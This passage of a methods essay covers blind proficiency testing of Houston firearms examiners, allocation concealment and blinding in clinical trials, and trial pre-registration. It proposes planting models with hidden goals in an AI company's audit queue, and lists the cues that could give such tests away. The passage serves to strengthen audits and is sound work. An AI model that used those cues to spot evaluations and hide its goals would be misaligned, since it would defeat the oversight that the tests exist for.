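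Of the remaining 558 comparisons, 386 were of items from the same gun, 143 were of items from different guns, and 29 were of fragments and other items unfit for comparison. Examiners never declared a match between items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. They answered "inconclusive" 225 times. Neuman and colleagues give this as 40.3 per cent of the comparisons that had a definite answer, but that percentage is based on all 558, including the 29 unfit items. The correct share of the 529 comparisons with a definite answer is 42.5 per cent.

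Several features of the programme make its clean record less impressive. Each conclusion was the agreed view of two examiners, and the second could normally see the first one's notes. When the laboratory hid those notes in its 40 blind verifications, the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight. The firearms section's manager, who also trained examiners, helped to make the evidence, decided what result to expect and judged whether the actual result was satisfactory. The examiners ruled out matches between bullets only when the guns differed in design, for example in the number of grooves in the barrel. They never ruled out a match using the finer marks that are supposed to distinguish guns of the same model, so the programme did not test how often such exclusions are wrong.

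### Whether "inconclusive" is an error

The same answers give very different error rates depending on what one does with the 225 inconclusive ones.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors on pairs from the same gun | Errors on pairs from different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0 of 267 | 0 of 37 |
| Count them as correct | 0 of 386 | 0 of 143 |
| Count them as errors | 119 of 386 (31%) | 106 of 143 (74%) |

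The choice also matters outside Houston. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) reported an announced study in which 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons. They estimated false-positive rates of 0.66 per cent for bullets and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases. Prosecutors cite such figures in court. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, well over 40 per cent of the answers in that study were inconclusive.

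Neuman and colleagues do not regard an inconclusive answer as an error. They compare it to the detection limit of a toxicology instrument, below which the laboratory reports no number because the method cannot support one. Bullets deform on impact, and some guns mark them poorly. An examiner forced to choose between a match and an exclusion would sometimes guess. In the 2023 test, one examiner mistakenly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers and chose the nearest definite one. The Houston laboratory also deliberately made many of its comparisons difficult.

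Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the opposite view in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). She argues that a student who answered "inconclusive" in an exam would get no marks, because the answer shows that the student does not know. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains the objection using thresholds. An examiner who may answer "inconclusive" has one threshold for declaring a match and another for excluding one. An examiner who moves them further apart will make fewer errors without getting any better at telling guns apart. These thresholds differ from a detection limit because each firearms examiner sets them privately. A toxicologist establishes a detection limit beforehand with samples of known strength, and it is the same for everyone who uses the instrument.

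In a dispute over handwriting, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) take a middle position. Their *Reply to Kukucka* counts inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct answers, and reports both rates. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) recommends much the same for firearms, using a table with all three possible answers. It points out that a method that always gave "inconclusive" would have no false matches and no false exclusions, just like a perfect method. In Houston's table, examiners correctly matched 69 per cent of the pairs from the same gun but correctly excluded only 26 per cent of those from different guns. They answered "inconclusive" 2.4 times as often for different guns as for the same gun. If casework resembles the tests, an inconclusive answer is mild evidence in a suspect's favour, which a jury would miss if it treated the answer as neutral.

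The table is the best of these solutions because it leaves nothing out, but it does not show whether a particular inconclusive answer was justified. That depends on whether the marks were good enough to support a conclusion, which somebody has to decide before seeing the examiner's answer. Houston's firearms managers usually had a view on this but, as Neuman and colleagues acknowledge, did not record it consistently.

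Examiners may also answer "inconclusive" more often when they know they are being tested. The Texas Forensic Science Commission notes that about a fifth of the comparisons belonged to tests that examiners had recognised, although Neuman and colleagues describe the examiners as truly blind. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, reanalysed the data with Peter Stout, the head of the laboratory, and others in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025). Undark reports that examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5 per cent more likely to answer "inconclusive". If this holds generally, studies in which examiners know they are being tested understate how often they reach a definite conclusion in real cases, and perhaps how often they are wrong.

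The evidence for it is still thin. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests. Because recognition was not randomly assigned, those examiners' habits or the material in those cases could explain some of the difference. Stout himself doubts that results from so few people apply to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the United States. Other researchers have objected to the analysis, and the journal's editor told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation.

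### What the programme costs

The Houston laboratory introduced blind testing without a substantial increase in its budget. In 2018 it spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests, nearly all of it on blood samples, and about $28,000 on announced tests from outside vendors. The mock firearms evidence cost nothing because the laboratory made it with guns that it already had, that belonged to its staff or that the police were about to destroy.

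Labour is the larger expense, but Hundl and colleagues do not give a figure for it. Five members of the Quality Division worked on the programme alongside their other duties, and Hundl and colleagues conclude that a laboratory needs at least two full-time people for it. The programme also takes analysts' time, since a section that meets the 5 per cent target does roughly one mock case for every twenty real ones.

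Managers from seven other American laboratory systems met the Houston staff in 2018 to discuss the obstacles to blind testing. CSAFE's summary of the meeting lists eight main obstacles, including cost, making realistic cases and making sure that nobody releases a test result as a real one. Many participants came from laboratories that had never tried blind testing, so these were largely expectations rather than accounts of money spent. These expectations do not contradict Houston's experience, but Houston had advantages that others lack. It already had a quality division, and its police force was willing to lend case numbers, officers' names and confiscated guns. A laboratory with three analysts and no quality division would have to ask one analyst to make the tests, and the other two would soon learn to recognise that person's work.

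The Dutch national police ran a smaller programme, with 21 mock cartridge-case comparisons alongside 779 real cases. Examiners recognised three of the 21 as mock because a single request contained cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which real requests rarely did. Making mock cases harder than usual, as this combination did, risks making them easier to recognise.

### Unannounced planted models in an audit queue

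An AI company could test its auditors in the same way. Suppose an audit team examines every model the company wants to release or use internally. A separate unit, reporting to senior management rather than to the audit team or the teams that train models, would act as key holder. It would make models with a planted goal, and decoys with the same starting point and a similar amount of further training but no planted goal. It would submit both on the usual form, under the name of a training team that had agreed to this. A case manager would act as intermediary between that team and the auditors, passing on documents in a fixed order and taking questions. The auditors would know that such tests happen but not when.

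Most of what gave the Houston tests away has a counterpart here:

- *Records.* A file name, a creation date or the account that started the training run could reveal the key holder, as the chain of custody did for one fingerprint.
- *Shared origins.* Two auditors who compared notes might find that their models had nearly identical parameters, like the two drug samples with matching spectra. An auditor might also recognise a model that the company keeps for research, as the examiner recognised the reference gun.
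- *Excessive neatness.* A goal planted by a short, narrow course of training might stand out more sharply than one that emerged in the course of ordinary training.
- *Absence of consequences.* Real models have colleagues waiting for them, launch dates and early users. A model that nobody asks about is probably a test.

The small number of audits is a harder problem. Houston's toxicologists received about 14 mock samples a month among hundreds of real ones. A company may have only a few major models at a time, and its auditors will know each by name. The key holder could hide tests more easily among intermediate versions and models adapted for internal use, because these are more numerous and less familiar. Even so, at Houston's rate of 5 per cent, a team that did five audits a month would receive only three tests a year, far too few to establish a low error rate. More tests would give better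 estimates but would also lead the auditors to expect them.

Finding a hidden goal can also unblind an auditor. Matches between bullets are common, so a match does not suggest a test, but if hidden goals are rare in real models, an auditor who finds one will suspect that somebody planted it. The planted goals should therefore include modest ones that ordinary training might produce, such as a preference for answers that look thorough. The auditor should record the finding before recording any suspicion of a test, and the company should replace Houston's one-dollar penalty with a stricter rule that everyone treats a finding as real until the key holder says otherwise. Dismissing a real hidden goal as a test would do much more harm than raising an alarm over a planted one. The key holder would have to step in before the company cancelled a launch because of a test. Physicists face the same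 difficulty when they inject fake signals into their data.

The Texas table needs another column for scoring these audits, because an auditor can correctly detect a hidden goal but misidentify it. The grader would count, separately for planted models and decoys, how often auditors named the planted goal, named a different goal, answered "inconclusive" or reported no hidden goal. Auditors should also state how confident they are in each answer, as *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* recommends for firearms examiners. An auditor who answers "inconclusive" but puts the probability of a hidden goal at 80 per cent still gives the company useful information, and the grader can check such probabilities against the key over many audits.

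Before an audit, the key holder can prepare a way to check whether an inconclusive verdict is justified, which Houston's managers mostly did not do. The key holder would give several planted models and decoys to analysts who have the auditors' tools and know the planted goal, but not which models have it. If these analysts cannot tell the planted models from the decoys, "inconclusive" is the right verdict. If they can, the evidence was there and an auditor who answers "inconclusive" has missed it, though perhaps only for lack of time or of a hint about where to look.

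The company must also decide beforehand what it will do after an inconclusive verdict. If it would release the model anyway, an inconclusive verdict on a planted model has the same result as noticing nothing, and the company should count it as a miss when judging how well its audits protect it. If it would hold the model back, each inconclusive verdict on a decoy causes an unnecessary delay.

The answer key for a blind test may be wrong. One of Houston's drug analysts reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Similarly, a decoy model has no planted goal but may well have learned a proxy goal that nobody intended. When an auditor reports a goal in a decoy, the key holder should test the model's behaviour for that goal before the grader counts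 the report as a false alarm.

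## Allocation concealment and blinded assessment in clinical trials

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not, and three precautions protect the comparison. *Random assignment* assigns each patient to a group by chance. *Allocation concealment* hides the next assignment from whoever decides whether a patient enters the trial, until that patient's entry is final. After that, *blinding* hides the assignment from the patients, the staff who care for them, the assessors who judge the outcome, or some combination of these.

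Allocation concealment and blinding prevent different errors, though people often confuse them. Without concealment, a doctor may know that the next patient will get the new drug. According to *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, the doctor may then describe the trial differently or approach only patients who seem likely to do well. The groups then differ before treatment begins, and later blinding cannot correct this. Blinding addresses bias that arises after allocation. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* explains that patients who know their group may expect more or less from the treatment, follow instructions less carefully or look for help elsewhere, and staff may give one group more attention. Assessors who know a patient's group may see the improvement they expect.

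### The streptomycin trial

For a long time, doctors formed comparison groups by alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. This is fair if everyone keeps to it, but the doctor always knows what the next patient will get. In 1933 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill reported that the groups in a British Medical Research Council trial of serum for pneumonia were unequal in size, which meant that somebody had not kept to the alternation. Chalmers (2010), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*, argues that Hill later turned to random numbers mainly to stop doctors from knowing assignments in advance, rather than because statistical theory required them.

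The Council used Hill's scheme to test streptomycin, a new antibiotic, against tuberculosis of the lungs. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) reprints the original description. Hill drew up a random series for each sex at each hospital and put the assignments in sealed envelopes marked only with the hospital's name and a number. The central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted a patient, and then told the hospital whether the patient would get streptomycin and bed rest or bed rest alone. Neither the investigators nor the coordinator knew the series.

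The scheme also protected the trial from outside pressure. Streptomycin was so scarce in Britain that the BBC broadcast emergency appeals for it. When doctors lobbied for a particular patient, the organisers could truthfully say that they did not decide who got the drug. Yoshioka reports that when a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the Council obtained streptomycin for him outside the trial rather than interfere with its admissions.

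The MRC streptomycin trial was only partly blinded. Crofton (2004), who ran the trial at one of the hospitals, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that the patients did not know they were in a trial, but there was no placebo and the doctors knew who was getting the drug. The three specialists who graded the monthly chest X-rays and the bacteriologists who tested the sputum did not know which group each patient was in. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. An assessor's hopes can hardly affect a count of deaths, but doctors who knew the groups could still have cared for them differently. A placebo might not have kept those doctors blind for long, because Crofton soon noticed on the ward that one group was doing better.

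### How staff have deciphered assignments

Sealed envelopes conceal allocation only if nobody looks inside before enrolling the patient. Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues (2017), in *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial*, describe a 1990s trial of hernia surgery in which the clinicians held the envelopes. The new operation was likely to need a longer general anaesthetic, which made it seem less suitable for old and frail patients. Among the first 327 patients, the median age was 59 in the new-operation group and 63 in the control group. The gaps were much wider for three clinicians who had enrolled 97 of these patients (57 against 72, 33 against 69 and 47 against 72). One surgeon's records showed that some envelopes had never been used and others had been opened out of order. The organisers excluded the three clinicians' patients from the final analysis.

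The trial then switched to a central telephone line, where clinicians had to give a patient's details before they heard the assignment, and the age gap disappeared. Kennedy and colleagues credit the better concealment, but the new system also balanced the groups by age as patients enrolled, so the gap would probably have shrunk even if some clinicians could still guess the next assignment. The missing envelopes are good evidence of tampering, but the later age balance is weaker evidence that the telephone system stopped it.

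Staff have found several other ways round concealment:

- *Light.* Junior doctors in one trial held envelopes up to a bright lamp so that they would not have to bother their seniors with the more involved treatment late at night, according to *Planning a clinical research study*.
- *Extra envelopes.* A clinician can open several and use the one with the preferred treatment.
- *Timing.* A clinician who knows the next assignment can hold a patient back until a suitable one comes up.
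- *Logs.* In a survey cited by Kennedy and colleagues, 16 per cent of clinicians with experience of recruiting for trials had kept a record of past assignments to help them predict the next.

A log is useful because many trials balance their groups in small blocks. If each block of four patients contains two of each treatment, anyone who has seen the first three assignments knows the fourth. Kennedy and colleagues mention a trial whose staff subverted even a central telephone service, probably because its blocks were predictable. The junior doctors with the lamp had no stake in the result but wanted a quieter night, so recruiting staff who are neutral about the treatment is not enough.

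### What the precautions do to the results

Most research on this question uses odds ratios. In the streptomycin trial, the odds of dying within six months were 4 to 51 with the drug and 15 to 37 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.19. A lower odds ratio means a larger benefit. To measure the effect of a precaution, researchers divide the odds ratio found without it by the odds ratio found with it. If this ratio of odds ratios is 0.64, leaving out the precaution lowers the odds ratio by 36 per cent, which exaggerates the benefit. A treatment with a true odds ratio of 0.80 would then appear to have one of 0.51.

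*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses of care in pregnancy and childbirth. A meta-analysis pools trials that address the same question, so the paper could compare well-concealed and badly concealed trials of similar treatments. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41 per cent, and trials whose reports left concealment unclear exaggerated them by 30 per cent. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated them by 17 per cent.

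These figures come from comparing different trials, and a trial with poor concealment may have other faults. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) avoided most of this problem in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* by using 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, nearly always in the same patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.64 (95 per cent interval 0.43 to 0.96).

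In the trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78 per cent of patients. The unblinded assessors saw fewer treatment failures than the blinded ones, by 35 per cent among treated patients and 18 per cent among controls. In a typical trial, reclassifying just 3 per cent of the patients would have removed the difference between the two estimates of the treatment's effect. By 2025, 43 trials with both kinds of assessor had usable results, and the unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by an average of 29 per cent, with an interval from 8 to 45 per cent.

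*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, provides contrary evidence. It compared blinded and unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. The results were separated by who was unblinded and who reported the outcome, because "double-blind" can mean different things in different trials.

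| Who was not blinded | Who determined the outcome | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The patients themselves | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| Carers | Carers, through decisions such as readmission | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Carers | Blinded patients or observers | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
| Assessors | The assessors, on subjective outcomes | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

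None of these results shows a clear average effect. Moustgaard and colleagues estimated that trials with poor concealment exaggerated treatment effects by about 10 per cent, far below the 1995 figure. They had not planned that analysis, and the intervals for all three of its estimates were consistent with no effect.

### Why these studies disagree

Imprecision explains some of the disagreement. The MetaBLIND result for patients who reported their own outcomes is compatible with anything from an exaggeration of 39 per cent to a sizeable effect in the opposite direction. The result for assessors is more precise and rules out an average exaggeration of 36 per cent in the trials it covers. But its interval overlaps that of Hróbjartsson and colleagues between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of around 10 per cent would fit both studies.

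MetaBLIND also compared different trials, which may differ in more than their blinding. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions, with broad entry criteria and little control over whether patients take their medicine, may use blinding less often and also find smaller benefits. This would hide an exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. Blinding may also have failed during some trials classed as blinded.

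The trials with two sets of assessors have a different weakness, which is that they are rare and unusual. Of the 21 in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, whereas about half the trials in MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors tested drugs. In the larger pool, the exaggeration was greater for treatments other than drugs.

The evidence is mixed for the natural explanation that blinding matters for subjective outcomes but not objective ones. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* seems to support it, reporting almost no effect of unblinded assessors when studies mixed the two kinds of outcome and a clear effect for subjective outcomes alone. But its estimate for subjective yes-or-no outcomes is the 0.64 from the trials with two sets of assessors, so the contrast may reflect the type of study instead. MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors covered only subjective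 outcomes, and its estimates moved slightly in the opposite direction to what the explanation predicts, rising from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective.

Lack of blinding may also affect reported harms, which the average effect on benefits does not measure. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found a ratio of 0.68 where patients were not blinded, meaning that unblinded trials reported lower odds of harm from the treatment. MetaBLIND found a similar ratio for harms, 0.64, in trials that were not double-blind, though the interval just included no effect.

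The trials with two sets of assessors are better evidence that knowing the assignment can distort judgement, because they hold nearly everything else constant. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded trial exaggerates by a third. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials continue to blind where they can. Blinding an assessor is often cheap, and nobody can yet predict which trials need it.

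### When blinding is impossible, and how trials check it

Allocation concealment is possible for any treatment because the assignment only has to stay secret until the patient has entered the trial. Blinding has to continue during treatment, so it is not always possible. A surgeon knows which operation they are performing, and patients know whether they are receiving psychotherapy. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 258 trials from four leading journals and found that 59 per cent were at least partly unblinded.

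Such trials can often still blind the assessor, for example by sending X-rays to a specialist elsewhere, as the streptomycin trial did. But assessors can sometimes tell which treatment a patient received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials where this had clearly happened, for instance because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment.

Researchers can check whether blinding held by asking people to guess the assignments. For each group, the Bang index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so the value expected by chance is zero. In a trial of massage-like treatment, *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?* reports that the index for outcome assessors was 0.09 in the treated group and −0.10 in the control group, both compatible with chance. One of the three assessors answered "I do not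 know" every time.

Patients can guess their assignment correctly even if no one leaked it, because those who recover on a drug that works well will guess that they received it. A guess made early, before the treatment has had time to work, is easier to interpret. The 2001 version of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials, included a check on the success of blinding, but such checks have since fallen out of favour.

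The current CONSORT checklist has 30 items, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* says authors should use it instead of the 2010 version. Authors must report how they concealed assignments, and the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives central web systems and foil-lined envelopes as examples. The foil prevents people from reading an assignment by holding the envelope up to a bright lamp.

### Coded networks

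An interpretability audit can copy a clinical trial's design when someone trains the networks for the audit, because the trainer can then assign the training conditions at random. For the maze network, the condition is where the cheese was during training. One version would train 20 networks, each under one of the five placements proposed earlier: one of the four corners, or anywhere in the maze.

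1. The trainer fixes the architecture, the length of training, a different set of starting parameters for each network, and a rule for rejecting failed runs.
2. A program draws one of the five placements at random for each network, and the trainer trains all 20.
3. The key holder gives each network a random file name, removes dates and training logs, and keeps the key.
4. The analyst names a placement for every network, with a probability, and submits all 20 answers before seeing any result.
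5. The grader scores the answers without knowing which team or method produced them.

The first step serves the same purpose as allocation concealment. Without it, a trainer who hopes to find corner goals could call a run "failed" because the mouse ignored the corner, and train a replacement, which would be equivalent to skipping an envelope. A program should apply the rule, which might require a network to reach the cheese in 95 per cent of mazes like those it was trained on. Networks trained with the cheese placed anywhere have a harder task and may fail more often, so the trainer should report the number of failures for each placement.

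An analyst who guesses has a one-in-five chance with each network and will get 4 of the 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.8. The chance of getting at least 7 right by guessing is 8.7 per cent, at least 8 is 3.2 per cent and at least 9 is 1.0 per cent. The program should draw each placement independently, because an analyst who knew that each placement had exactly four networks could use confident answers about some networks to narrow down the others, much as a clinician can use a log of past assignments to predict the next one.

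An analyst can score well above chance without learning anything about which corner a network prefers. Suppose the analyst can tell whether a network was trained with the cheese anywhere or in a corner, but cannot tell one corner from another. This analyst will be right about all 4 of the "anywhere" networks and, on average, a quarter of the 16 others, for an expected total of 8 out of 20. The grader should therefore publish a table comparing the analyst's answers with the true placements, as well as the total.

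An analyst could also score well without any interpretability, by running the networks and watching where the mouse goes. One way to deal with this is to give the same 20 networks to two teams. One team sees only the mouse's behaviour, and the other can also examine the internals. Only the second team's improvement over the first counts in favour of the method for reading internals.

The key records where the cheese was placed in training rather than what goal the network learned, so a grader who uses it can mark a correct analysis wrong. Suppose a network trained with the cheese in the top-right corner learned to look for cheese. An analyst who sees this might answer "anywhere" and lose a point. Before the analysis starts, the key holder should test each network on mazes with the cheese in new places and record how often the mouse goes to the cheese, to a corner or to neither. The grader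 can then score the analyst's description of the goal separately from the guess about training.

Scoring a choice among five placements needs no judgement, so blinding the grader adds little, just as blinding the assessor adds little to a count of deaths. Blinding matters more when analysts describe goals in their own words, because the grader must judge whether each description is right. If the grader generously accepts a doubtful description for one network out of 20, a score of 7 becomes 8, and the probability of scoring at least that well by chance falls from 8.7 to 3.2 per cent.

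Even with the teams' names removed, a mention of "channel 55" or "sparse autoencoder features" would reveal the method to the grader. Someone else should therefore cut each answer down to a statement about what the network pursues. Similarly, before Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how subjective each trial's outcome was for their review, a colleague blanked out the parts of the report that compared blinded and unblinded results.

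The key holder can measure the grader's leniency by mixing in some answers that belong to a different network. These should match the network they are paired with only about as often as chance would produce, so a grader who accepts many more of them is too lenient. After grading, the grader should guess which team wrote each answer. As in a trial, correct guesses do not necessarily mean that blinding failed, because a grader who expects one team to do better will attribute the good answers to it, and will often be right if that team is better.

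## Registering trial outcomes in advance

A trial's published report can mislead even if blinded assessors record every outcome fairly, because the trialists choose what to report after seeing the results. Most trials measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, often at several times. Outcome switching means dropping a planned outcome, adding a new one or promoting a minor one to the main result, without telling the reader.

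Trialists who choose among many outcomes run the same risk as an analyst who tests all 128 channels of the maze network. If a treatment has no effect and its trial tests 14 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent threshold, there is a 51 per cent chance of at least one significant difference and a 30 per cent chance of at least one in the treatment's favour. Real outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, but trialists can also choose among analyses. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) cites a simulation in which freedom over five choices common in psychology raised the rate of false positives from 5 to over 60 per cent. Pre-registration makes such choices visible because trialists publish a dated plan before they have any results, and anyone can compare it with the paper.

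### How registration became compulsory

The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew out of a 1997 US law meant to help the public find trials they could join, according to Ross and colleagues in *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov*. At first, researchers registering a trial were not asked for its primary outcome, the one on which the trial's success mainly depends.

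To guard against selective reporting, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) decided that its journals would consider a trial starting on or after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient (ICMJE, *Clinical Trials Registration*). In *Registration of clinical trials*, Bhatt (2008) recalls that companies and researchers feared this would be burdensome and stifle competition, but that the response was overwhelming. A 2007 US law added a legal duty to register, according to *Comparative Effectiveness Research*.

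A trial's registry entry now has 24 items. ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials* says that a registration is inadequate if any item is missing or uninformative, and that registering after the trial has started serves none of the policy's purposes. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* lists the core contents, including the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, who may take part and the target number of patients. The target matters because trialists without one could test the data repeatedly and stop when the results look favourable. The list does not include the statistical analysis, which trialists usually set out in a longer protocol or a separate analysis plan.

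An outcome also needs a time point. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe a hepatitis C trial that planned to report whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. When they pointed out that this result was missing, the journal's editors replied that the paper did give a four-week result. But that result came from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment, so it was a different outcome.

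Registration also makes it possible to identify trials that are never published. Ross and colleagues found low publication rates even among registered trials. Nobody could have calculated those rates without a list of the trials that had started.

### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether registration affected trial results. They collected 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year. Trials this large rarely go unpublished, so missing studies were unlikely to distort the comparison.

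| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

The later trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that registration contributed to the fall. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the trialists had been free to choose their main result afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57 per cent.

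Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. Tougher comparisons cannot explain it, because placebos were about equally common in both periods. Industry influence cannot explain it either, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably have favoured positive results. A shortage of promising drugs seemed unlikely, because regulators had already approved all the treatments. But Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that better routine care had left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials.

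A change in what the trials measured explains little of the fall in the share showing a benefit. By a count from the paper's tables, about half of the earlier trials used a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as the primary outcome, compared with 4 of the later ones. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, and 1 of the 21 later ones did.

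The dates are a more serious problem. Kaplan and Irvin describe the later trials as registered prospectively, but they mean registered before publication. Eighteen of the 25 had begun before 2000, the year the registry opened, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Registration can't have shaped the original plans of those 18 trials, though it could still have restrained the trialists if it came before they analysed their data. And because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show cause.

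An 8 per cent success rate may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### Exploratory and confirmatory results

The 12 benefits on other outcomes may be real, but supporters of pre-registration would call them exploratory, meaning that researchers found them by looking through the data for something interesting. A confirmatory result comes from a test that the researchers specified before seeing the data. The usual 5 per cent error rate applies to a single confirmatory test, but nobody can say what the rate is for the best of an unstated number of exploratory tests. The remedy is to test the exploratory finding on new patients.

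Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, points out that neither statisticians nor philosophers have agreed on a formal definition of the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research. The distinction still has a modest practical use, because it helps readers see which results had a chance to fail. Researchers who pre-register can run any further analysis they like, provided they label it as exploratory. Critics often say that pre-registration forbids exploration, and in PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian reports hearing this and similar misconceptions at a Royal Society workshop in 2024.

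### Outcomes dropped and added without notice

A public plan restrains trialists only if somebody checks it. Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the protocol or, failing that, with the registry entry from before the trial began. They counted declared changes as correct, because the CONSORT standard allows trialists to change their outcomes if they say so and explain why.

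The trialists had planned 97 primary outcomes. They reported 74 correctly, reported four as something other than primary outcomes, and did not report the other 19. They also did not report 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, and they added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy that called for a correction.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the other two journals published their seven online. The editors gave various reasons:

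- *Space.* Two journals said that they had no room for every planned outcome, yet the papers in the sample added an average of 5.4 undeclared ones.
- *Responsibility.* *JAMA* regarded errors in a registry entry as mainly a matter for those who oversee the registries. *The New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could make the comparison themselves.
- *Judgement.* Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship".

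The last reply is right about plans, but it does not justify changing them without saying so. The trialists had declared only about one in seven of the new outcomes.

The totals depend on how one counts outcomes. In a companion paper on the trialists' responses, Goldacre and colleagues describe a trial in which they had counted 21 undeclared outcomes. The trialists objected that these were repeated measurements on the same depression and anxiety scales. The hepatitis case shows why time points matter, but 21 measurements of two symptoms are unlikely to be 21 separate attempts to mislead. The finding that 13 of the 67 trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether depends less on the method of counting.

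The project did not test whether the switches made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that included eight earlier studies of this question. Switching favoured significant results in half of the trials, and the reviewers thought this was an underestimate.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect their data. If the editors accept the plan, they commit to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. In effect, this blinds the editors and reviewers to the results when they decide what to publish. More than 350 journals had adopted the format by 2024.

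*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Selective reporting may not explain all of that gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, because a negative result will still be published, and those who choose the format may already be more careful. The gap is smaller in two comparisons that combined registered reports with ordinary pre-registered studies. *Preregistration in practice* gives their figures as 64 against 79 per cent and 48 against 66 per cent.

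Parapsychology offers a rough check, because most scientists believe the effects it studies do not exist. If they are right, about 5 per cent of honest tests should be significant. One parapsychology journal used an early form of registered report. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found significant results in 8.4 per cent of tests in those papers (95 per cent interval 4.0 to 16.8) and 28.4 per cent of tests in ordinary ones. *Study preregistration*, a later comparison using a parapsychology registry, found significant results for 16 per cent of registered hypotheses and 46.6 per cent of others. Sixteen per cent is still well above chance, so registering a study without having the paper accepted in advance may have left some room for selection.

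### Vague plans and undeclared changes

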